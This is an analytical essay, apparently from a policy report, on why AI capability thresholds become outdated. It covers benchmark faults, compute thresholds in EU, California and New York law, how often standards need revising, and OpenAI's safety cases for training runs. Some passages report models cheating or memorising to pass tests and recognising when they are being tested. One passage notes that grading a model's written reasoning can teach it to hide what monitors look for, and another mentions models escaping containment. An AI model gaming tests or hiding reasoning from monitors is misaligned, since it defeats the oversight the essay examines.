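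OpenAI's audit also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. Better tests can't fix that, because a model may pass by reproducing a memorised solution. The two faults together made the highest scores especially hard to interpret, since a model that had memorised the published solution could pass even where the tests rejected other correct answers.

OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In July 2026, less than six months after the audit, OpenAI also withdrew its support for the replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

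A model can also pass a test without cheating and still produce poor work. According to the title of a note linked in METR's winter progress report, many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the projects they were written for. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the code, which the automated tests don't measure.

### FrontierMath, corrected and then saturated

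FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

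The corrected version was therefore useful for measuring progress for only about three months. Epoch's corrections made the scores easier to interpret, though they couldn't make the problems harder. If the answer key is wrong, a model with the right answer is marked wrong, so a score that levels off at 80% might reflect the limits of the model or of the key. After the correction, a near-perfect score was good evidence that the models had outgrown the problems.

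### What each fault does to a threshold

These histories involve three separate faults: errors in individual items, a ceiling, and a change in what the score means.

Errors in individual test items can skew a safety determination in either direction. Tests that reject correct answers make a model look weaker than it is, so its developer may add safeguards too late. Tests with loopholes make it look stronger, which may lead the developer to add safeguards too early. When a model is as close to the pass mark as GPT-5.2-Codex was on OpenAI's consistency benchmark, one faulty item may change the determination. Correcting the item fixes the problem, as long as the developer also rescores any model whose result was close to the pass mark.

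A test's ceiling doesn't matter if the threshold is well below it. METR's 2026 suite could still show that a model had passed four hours, even when it couldn't distinguish 20 hours from 200. If the threshold is near or above the ceiling, a low score can still show that a model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't show whether the model has reached it. Anthropic reached this point with its quick biology tests, and OpenAI with its three cyber benchmarks for High. The developer then needs harder tasks, and if it doesn't have them ready, it must make a precautionary classification or rely on judgement, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

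A change in what scores mean is harder to notice, because the scores can look normal. Every item may be sound and scores may be well below the maximum, while models increasingly pass items by remembering answers or cheating. Scores can also become a worse guide to other work, because developers can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check. Ability on those tasks may then grow faster than the ability that the threshold describes.

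The gap between tests and ordinary work is already large. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing projects that would take people weeks, where progress was easy to verify. One example is MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range and 35% in the four-to-eight-hour range. By type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

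OpenAI and METR don't measure task length or success in the same way, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the spread is probably too wide for differences in method to explain all of it. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automated test. A threshold of "16 hours" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which tasks it covers, who judges success, and what counts as cheating.

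Settling those questions changes the standard itself. If a company replaces automatically scored coding tasks with research tasks that its own staff must grade, it changes which models will need safeguards, even if the number in its framework stays the same. It should treat this as an amendment, record it in the changelog, and get approval from whoever approves changes to the text. Evaluation teams can fix a broken test item on their own, but they shouldn't redefine a threshold without that approval.

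## Compute thresholds in law and who may change them

Legislators have avoided most of the trouble with tests by defining their thresholds in training compute. A developer can forecast compute before the model exists, and there is no need to agree on what counts as cheating. But these thresholds go out of date too, and a government has to follow a legal procedure to change them.

### Why legislators chose compute

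The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as many. The US government also used 10<sup>26</sup> in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report to the government on models above that threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a compute threshold as a "regulatory trigger" for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluation.

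Compute thresholds were appealing in large part because they can be applied before a model is trained. The explanatory passages of the AI Act, cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, state that developers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by the AI developer Cohere, criticises compute thresholds but grants that outsiders can verify compute and that the same measure works for very different systems.

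Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study published by the EU, describe two ways of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, trained it on 20,000 chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the run used 40% of that capacity. The total is

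20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The other starts from the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token of training text. If Alder has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The two estimates, neither of which required testing the model, agree closely, and both put Alder above the EU's threshold and below California's.

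In practice, Erben and colleagues find that compute is harder to estimate for complex model designs and that developers' declarations are difficult to verify. They discuss comparing the two estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to check such claims, including those about compute. So although outsiders could in principle verify training compute, regulators still rely largely on what developers declare.

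### When the smaller model is more capable

The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI has not published either figure. As an illustration, if GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and GPT-5 took 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold would cover both models, but California's would cover only GPT-4.5.

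California's law would still cover OpenAI even if GPT-5 fell below the compute threshold. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But GPT-5 would not be a "frontier model", so duties that attach to individual frontier models would not apply to it. The law would not cover a company that had never trained a model above the threshold, even if its model matched GPT-5.

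The illustrative figures in Anthropic's footnote on effective scaling show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. If better algorithms triple what each operation achieves every year, an ability that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs only 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later (3<sup>2.1</sup> ≈ 10). If developers also triple their compute every year, a company whose largest training run took 10<sup>25</sup> operations reaches 10<sup>26</sup> in the same two years.

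These changes call for opposite corrections. A regulator has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve if it wants to keep covering the same dangerous ability, but raise it as training runs grow if it wants to cover only the few most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the second aim, saying that the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it can also exempt models that are still able to help someone build a weapon.

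The EU's threshold already covers many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), MLex reporter Luca Bertuzzi calls the threshold outdated and writes that "tens of models" would probably pass it in the coming months. Fewer models pass California's higher threshold, but Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects more to do so as computing improves and investment continues. If compute tripled each year, California's coverage would be about two years behind the EU's.

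### What crossing the EU's threshold means

The EU's compute threshold creates a legal presumption, which holds until someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and any model with such capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

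According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

This resembles a precautionary classification, because the stricter duties apply while there is uncertainty, but here the company must convince a public authority to lift them. A successful rebuttal would be a narrow decision, since it would exempt one model from those duties without changing the threshold.

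### Designating a single model

The Commission can also make a narrow decision in the other direction, by bringing in a model below the threshold. Suppose Alder's developer trains a smaller model, Birch, with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and better algorithms make it as capable as Alder. Birch is below 10<sup>25</sup>, so the presumption doesn't apply. The Commission could designate it in these steps:

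1. The Commission takes up the case on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.
2. It assesses Birch against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.
3. If it finds that Birch's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, it may designate Birch as a model with systemic risk.
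4. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment and gives neither the European Parliament nor national governments a veto, so the Commission can designate a model quickly if it has the evidence. The decision does not determine whether the next small model will be designated, although other developers could learn from it how the Commission interprets the criteria.

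The wording of Article 51 also covers a model that suitable technical evaluations show to have high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. Birch's provider might therefore, in principle, have to notify the Commission without waiting for a designation. But a provider can tell much more easily whether its model has crossed a compute threshold than whether its test results amount to "high impact".

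### Changing the number

The wide decision is to amend the threshold itself. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that lets it change specified parts of a law without passing a new one. It could raise or lower 10<sup>25</sup>, add further thresholds, or supplement compute with benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Act, sets out the procedure:

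1. The Commission consults experts named by the member states.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either body can block the act by objecting within three months. Either can also extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

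After the Commission adopts an act, the wait is usually three months and at most six, on top of the time needed to prepare it. The Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise the Commission holds it for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which Pinsent Masons calls a statutory duty. But the Act sets no date for a review, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. Designation, unlike amendment, is optional under the Act's wording.

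### Whether the EU has used either power

The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, and the consolidated text of Article 51 still gave 10<sup>25</sup>. Governments had been asking for a change for a year and a half. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that in January 2025 France wanted an update before the rules began to apply on 2 August that year. This was feasible, because an act adopted by the end of April could have completed the three-month period in time.

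In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to one.

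A likely obstacle to raising the threshold is that the Commission would have to be confident that none of the models released from scrutiny was dangerous, or be ready to designate those that were. The objection period doesn't explain the delay, since it lasts six months at most and never began.

There is also no sign that the Commission has designated a model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. The Commission appointed the panel only in June, and at the November meeting its members were still deciding the scope of their first projects. Uuk's newsletter from the day before covers the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, but mentions no designation. Neither account would necessarily mention one, so this evidence is only suggestive. A designation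 should appear in the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish.

The lack of designations is not surprising, because the Commission could enforce the rules for these models only from 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". It first used its formal powers on 29 August, when it sent requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. So many models are already above the threshold that the Commission may also have seen little need to consider models below it. The power to designate models will matter more if small models catch up, or if the Commission raises the threshold.

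### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's AI law but cannot change them. Every year, it must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect current technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It then sends recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

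Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations, by passing a bill, and it may ignore them. If the department recommended a new number in January 2027 and lawmakers adopted it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the illustrative threefold rate, developers would by then need only a third as much compute to reach the same ability. If the department expects this delay, it should recommend a number suited to the year the change takes effect.

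Even so, California's arrangement has one advantage over the EU's, which is that the department must give its view by a fixed date. Lawmakers who leave an outdated number in place therefore do so after receiving advice about it. The Commission can act but has no comparable deadline.

The review also covers the revenue test. Latham & Watkins explains that most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could train a model with well over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still avoid most of those duties. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

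### New York's law as amended

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally had two tests for a frontier model, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it.

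The amended law adopts California's definition of a frontier model, which keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but drops the cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that lawmakers replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

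Removing the cost test made the definition more durable in one respect. The price of an operation falls as chips improve, so a developer could eventually have trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations for less than $100 million and avoided the original law.

The amendment also passed quickly. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced it on 6 January 2026 and the governor signed it on 27 March, 80 days later, which is slightly shorter than the EU's normal objection period alone. But the governor and the legislature had already agreed on the changes, and they copied a definition that another state had already tested politically. A contested change to the compute threshold itself would probably take longer.

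The amended law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. But an agency normally can't rewrite a definition in a statute unless lawmakers expressly allow it, so changing the compute threshold probably still requires the legislature to act.

| Change | Who decides | Who can block it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: designate one model | Commission | Nobody has a veto, but the provider can seek reassessment | No deadline; reassessment possible after six months |
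| EU: amend 10<sup>25</sup> | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | Usually three months after adoption, at most six |
| California: amend 10<sup>26</sup> | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Governor, by veto | First advice due by 1 January 2027; no deadline for a bill |
| New York: amend 10<sup>26</sup> | Legislature | Governor, by veto | The 2026 amendments took 80 days |

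### The EU's Omnibus changed dates

The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The law mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their use, such as hiring, and not by training compute. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, 16 and 12 months earlier.

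The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. It did not change the compute threshold, although lawmakers were amending the Act and could have changed the number directly. Companies affected by the delay got more time to meet the requirements, but the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk stayed the same.

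In the negotiations, governments that wanted the EU to adjust its rules still wanted companies to know exactly when the rules would apply. In December 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported complaints from member states that the Commission's plan for the delay lacked clear criteria and predictability. Some asked what would happen if the tools companies needed to comply weren't ready even under the new timetable. A later compromise used fixed dates, and Denmark welcomed these "definitive deadlines" in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026).

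The final text of 8 July 2026 came more than seven months after that debate. The changes were in force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Companies therefore had the expense of preparing for a date that lawmakers were likely to move but hadn't yet moved.

### Stable numbers or flexible ones

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold fixed is that developers plan around it. A company that commits chips to a six-month training run needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends. A fixed threshold also saves work, because lawyers, engineers and regulators only have to agree once on how to count operations. When New York copied California's definition, a developer in both states could use one calculation for both laws.

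Stability matters less if changes come with notice. Legislators could apply a new threshold only to training runs that begin after they announce it. That would protect plans already under way, but it could exempt an efficient and dangerous model whose training began earlier. The EU would need its designation power to deal with such a model.

A capability test would be a much less stable replacement for the compute threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for a capabilities-based option alongside compute, but acknowledges that benchmarks can't yet provide legal certainty because models so often reach the maximum score and new benchmarks replace old ones. FrontierMath's corrected top tier lasted about three months, the same as the objection period for a delegated act. If the Commission had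 written that benchmark into a delegated act on the day Epoch published it, models could have outgrown it before the act took effect.

The argument for a flexible threshold is that an outdated one subjects many ordinary models to extra duties as compute grows and misses capable models as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. This would give the EU a scheduled review like California's, and the Commission would keep the power to act on the result.

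The EU's narrow powers work better when the threshold misses capable models than when it captures ordinary ones. The Commission can designate a few missed models individually, but exempting dozens of ordinary ones one at a time is slow. If each rebuttal took officials three weeks, 40 would take 120 working weeks, and the Act allows rebuttals only "exceptionally". Raising the threshold once would take less work, as Sunstein's argument about decision costs would predict.

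A higher threshold combined with individual designations would therefore be sensible for the EU. It would depend on the Commission designating capable models that fall below the higher threshold, and the Commission has yet to show that it can do this quickly. Until it has, keeping the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> is safer, even though this covers many models that probably don't need the attention.

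## How often a standard must be revised, and ways to need fewer revisions

California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions in the state's AI law once a year, and OpenAI has promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least as often. Whether a year is too long depends on how fast the models improve. If a capability doubles every *D* months and somebody revises the standard every *R* months, the capability grows between revisions by a factor of

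2<sup>*R*/*D*</sup>.

With a doubling time of four months, the best models' scores double three times in a year. By the next annual review, they are eight times as high as when the standard was drafted.

Drafters can allow for growth by leaving a margin. Let *b* be the factor by which models can improve before they reach a level that the standard doesn't deal with properly, such as one for which it lists no safeguards. The next revision must then come within

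*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*b*).

A sixfold margin covers about 2.6 doublings, because 2<sup>2.6</sup> ≈ 6. At four months per doubling, it lasts 10.3 months, so a yearly review would come about seven weeks late.

### Which doubling time to use

The best-known doubling times are for METR's time horizon. METR's own estimates, from January 2026, range from 89 to 196 days, depending on which years they cover. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the figure at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

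| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | How long a 6× margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 16.6 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 11.1 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 7.2× | 10.9 months |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 8× | 10.3 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 7.6 months |

METR's figures differ because progress sped up. The slowest estimate includes the early years, while the fastest covers only about two years of models, so one unusually strong model can change it more. METR calculated these figures before its March correction, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, out of roughly eight since the start of 2024, so it would lengthen the 89-day estimate by only a few days. The Institute's figure is for the 80% horizon, which need not grow at the same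 pace as the length of task models can manage half the time.

A developer that can't tell which estimate is right should probably plan with a short one. If it plans for 89 days and the correct figure is four months, it revises its standard less than three months early. The opposite mistake would leave the standard out of date for the same length of time, and perhaps nobody would notice.

The doubling time may also shrink. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, which would halve every period in the last column. A review schedule that suits normal progress would therefore be too slow at about the time a company reached that threshold.

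### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula measures how far models have moved along a scale, and someone still has to find out whether that distance matters. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and it may be no better at guiding a novice through laboratory work. But a small improvement could let a model complete a cyberattack if earlier models failed only at the last step.

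Growth also doesn't make every clause obsolete. A threshold such as "significantly help" a novice can keep its wording while one model after another passes it, because the developer only has to determine whether each model meets it, not amend the standard. Clauses become outdated when they depend on current technology, as do tests with a ceiling, lists of safeguards, and the top level of a framework. OpenAI's definition of Critical was still usable in 2026, but it had no accompanying safeguards.

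Time passes, too, between a model's improvement and the response. Someone has to detect the change, managers have to approve a response, and engineers have to build it. If *R* is now the interval between tests and *L* is the time needed for approval and engineering, the condition becomes

*R* + *L* ≤ *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*b*).

A company that tests every six months, takes one month to approve a change and three more to build the safeguards may need ten months in total. A 6× margin just covers that if the doubling time is four months. If the doubling time is 89 days, the margin lasts 7.6 months, and the safeguards could arrive more than two months late. The company would then need a margin of about 11× to keep the same schedule.

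Measurement error also reduces the margin. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval reached 40 hours, 3.5 times as much. If the true value was 40 hours, a 6× margin above the estimate was really only 1.7×. At four months per doubling, a margin of that size lasts three months instead of ten.

### What has held revisions up

The dates in Anthropic's changelog suggest that drafting is not always the slow part. The company took 392 days to go from version 1.0 of its policy to version 2.0, and 286 days from version 2.2 to the rewrite. The next four versions followed at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the first gap allowed fourfold growth. Even at 89 days per doubling, each of the last four gaps allowed growth of only 1.2 to 1.4 times.

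But Anthropic's frequent revisions weren't necessarily responses to better models. Version 3.2 dealt with the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and two of the other amendments reworded the threshold for automated research because its meaning had proved hard to define. Anthropic then published no new version for at least four months, during which it concluded that it had reached that threshold. The slow step was detecting the acceleration, as the company acknowledged in its prospectus.

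OpenAI did not revise its Preparedness Framework until its models had caught up with it. The company published version 2 on 15 April 2025 and accepted 490 days later that it was inadequate. At a four-month doubling time, that is long enough for about 16× growth. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the rewrite to models approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI then wrote new security requirements within weeks but took longer to meet them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes engineers reducing accounts' permanent access and removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

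Faster drafting would have done little to help a developer in either position. Anthropic needed better forecasts, and OpenAI needed to start the engineering sooner.

### Buffers and early warnings

Anthropic's first policy had an explicit margin. Tests were supposed to flag a model while it was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic also tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that only just passed one test could therefore grow by 4× before the next, which left

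6 ÷ 4 = 1.5×

in reserve. On the illustrative figures in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows 9× a year. Fourfold growth then takes 7.6 months and sixfold growth 9.8 months, so the company would have had about 2.2 months to respond after the second test.

Version 2.0 dropped the 6× buffer. Anthropic said that specific methods become outdated as research advances, and that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. Staff would instead estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's performance on the same tasks. Anthropic also dropped a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and instead required testers to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries.

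Anthropic was right that nobody could justify a sixfold compute buffer over a fourfold or tenfold one. The main objection to a buffer of any size is that it offers little protection if an ability appears suddenly within a single training run instead of improving steadily with compute. Still, uncertainty about the right margin is usually a reason for a larger one. When a release is close, an informal estimate can also shrink without anyone noticing, whereas Anthropic would have had to amend its policy to reduce the buffer.

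An early-warning level expresses the margin as an easier ability instead of an amount of compute. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations. It places a general capability threshold and several "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones. A small developer can then put off expensive testing, and working out the details of its safeguards, until a model passes one of the easier thresholds.

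An early warning is less useful if the easier ability doesn't appear long before the dangerous one. The easier ability can also appear too early to be informative, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests. Google DeepMind allows itself to move the alert level when an alert is premature, which may be sensible but weakens the warning if the company does it repeatedly.

### When to test again

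Under version 2.0, Anthropic also lengthened the time limit on its testing from three months to six. A new assessment was due after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of "post-training enhancements", which are improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. Anthropic had found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods.

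How much the longer interval matters depends on the pace of progress. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by 1.7× in three months and 2.8× in six. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows by 2× and 4.1×. Even the largest of these increases would have fit inside a 6× margin. One good test a year is also sometimes more useful than four bad ones, and a rigid calendar leads to trivial breaches. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late, which allows growth of only 2% even if capabilities double every 89 days. The longer interval would be easier to defend if Anthropic hadn't dropped the margin in the same version of the policy.

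A compute trigger needs less adjustment than a calendar because it adapts to how fast compute grows. If effective compute grew 81× a year instead of 9×, Anthropic would reach its fourfold trigger in 3.8 months instead of 7.6, without anyone amending the policy. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework set a tighter trigger, with a new evaluation at every doubling of effective compute.

The trigger's main fault is that it misses improvements that use little extra compute, such as better tools or prompting, which can add abilities after training has finished. Anthropic therefore needed the six-month limit as well.

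In version 3, Anthropic combined a calendar with triggers of a different kind. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These triggers fit the way models improve, since a new model can arrive a week after a report. But they are less mechanical than the old fourfold rule, because someone at Anthropic decides what is "significant".

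A numerical trigger isn't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI proposes perplexity as the measure for future capability limits and has published its models' progress on it. But InfoCom reports that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

### Expiry dates

A clause or finding with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, whereas a missed review has no automatic effect. The developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, could decide that its finding about automated research lapses after six months. To keep relying on the finding after that, the developer would have to test the model again with whatever tools had become available.

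The effect of a review deadline depends on what lapses when it passes. If a safeguard lapses, anyone who dislikes it can get rid of it by stalling the review. If permission to train or release models lapses instead, delay hurts the company, which then has a reason to finish the review. Permissions should therefore expire, and safeguards should stay in force until someone replaces them.

The main objection is that people can renew a clause without rethinking it. The European Commission's power to amend the compute threshold renews by default every five years, so the date gives no one much reason to reconsider it. Lawmakers can also move a deadline shortly before it arrives, as they did with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. How well a date works also depends on the forecast used to set it. Growth over six months is 1.9× if the doubling time is 196 days, and more than twice that if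 it is 89 days.

An expiry condition avoids some of these problems. Alder's developer could make its finding lapse when a new tool raised the model's score by half or when someone found a flaw in the test. But the right conditions are hard to think of beforehand.

### Keeping the criterion general

The most ambitious way to need fewer revisions is to write a criterion so general that better models don't make it obsolete, and to argue separately that each model meets it. A safety case does this by arguing from evidence that a particular system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough" to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. That criterion doesn't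 mention any test, score or filter, so it can stay the same when those change.

In Alder's case, the developer might claim that public access to the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a biological catastrophe. It would support this with narrower claims: the filters stop dangerous answers, staff fix jailbreaks before they spread, and thieves can't get the weights. Test results and security audits would support each one. If the next model were better at getting around filters, the developer would need new evidence for the claim about filters, but it could reuse much of the argument about theft. Under a standard that listed the required filters, the developer would have to amend the list first.

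Someone still has to write and check an argument for every model. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. That saves time when the models are alike, but it could hide an important difference between them.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied this idea to frontier reinforcement learning runs. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

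1. The team responsible for the run writes a safety case. It covers alignment training, the isolation of the model, and live monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head or a vice president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
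4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines also cover what the argument should include. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what monitors look for.

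The fourth step works as an expiry condition. OpenAI's permission to train depends on particular assumptions, and OpenAI must plan for stopping if one of them may be false. In July, it might have helped to write down the claim that the evaluation environment was sealed and assign someone to attack it. Companies, unlike courts, lack a person whose job is to argue the other side, and the dissent report partly provides this.

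The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the release of models or their use inside the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. The reported slowdown is some evidence that the process constrains the company, but it doesn't show that any particular safety argument was sound.

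The dissenter and all the leaders with a veto work for OpenAI. The company says it will use performance reviews to hold senior leaders responsible for their runs, and will give its Safety and Security Committee and auditors access to the safety cases. These measures are useful, but executives who want the next model still judge whether the argument for training it is good enough.

The main objection to general criteria is that they leave the company to judge whether it has met them. An outsider with the test results can see whether a model has passed a numerical threshold, but two competent people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether it makes a "strong argument", and then the company's own view prevails. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Anthropic goes further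 and writes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, though, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision about its own models, and outside reviewers only comment.

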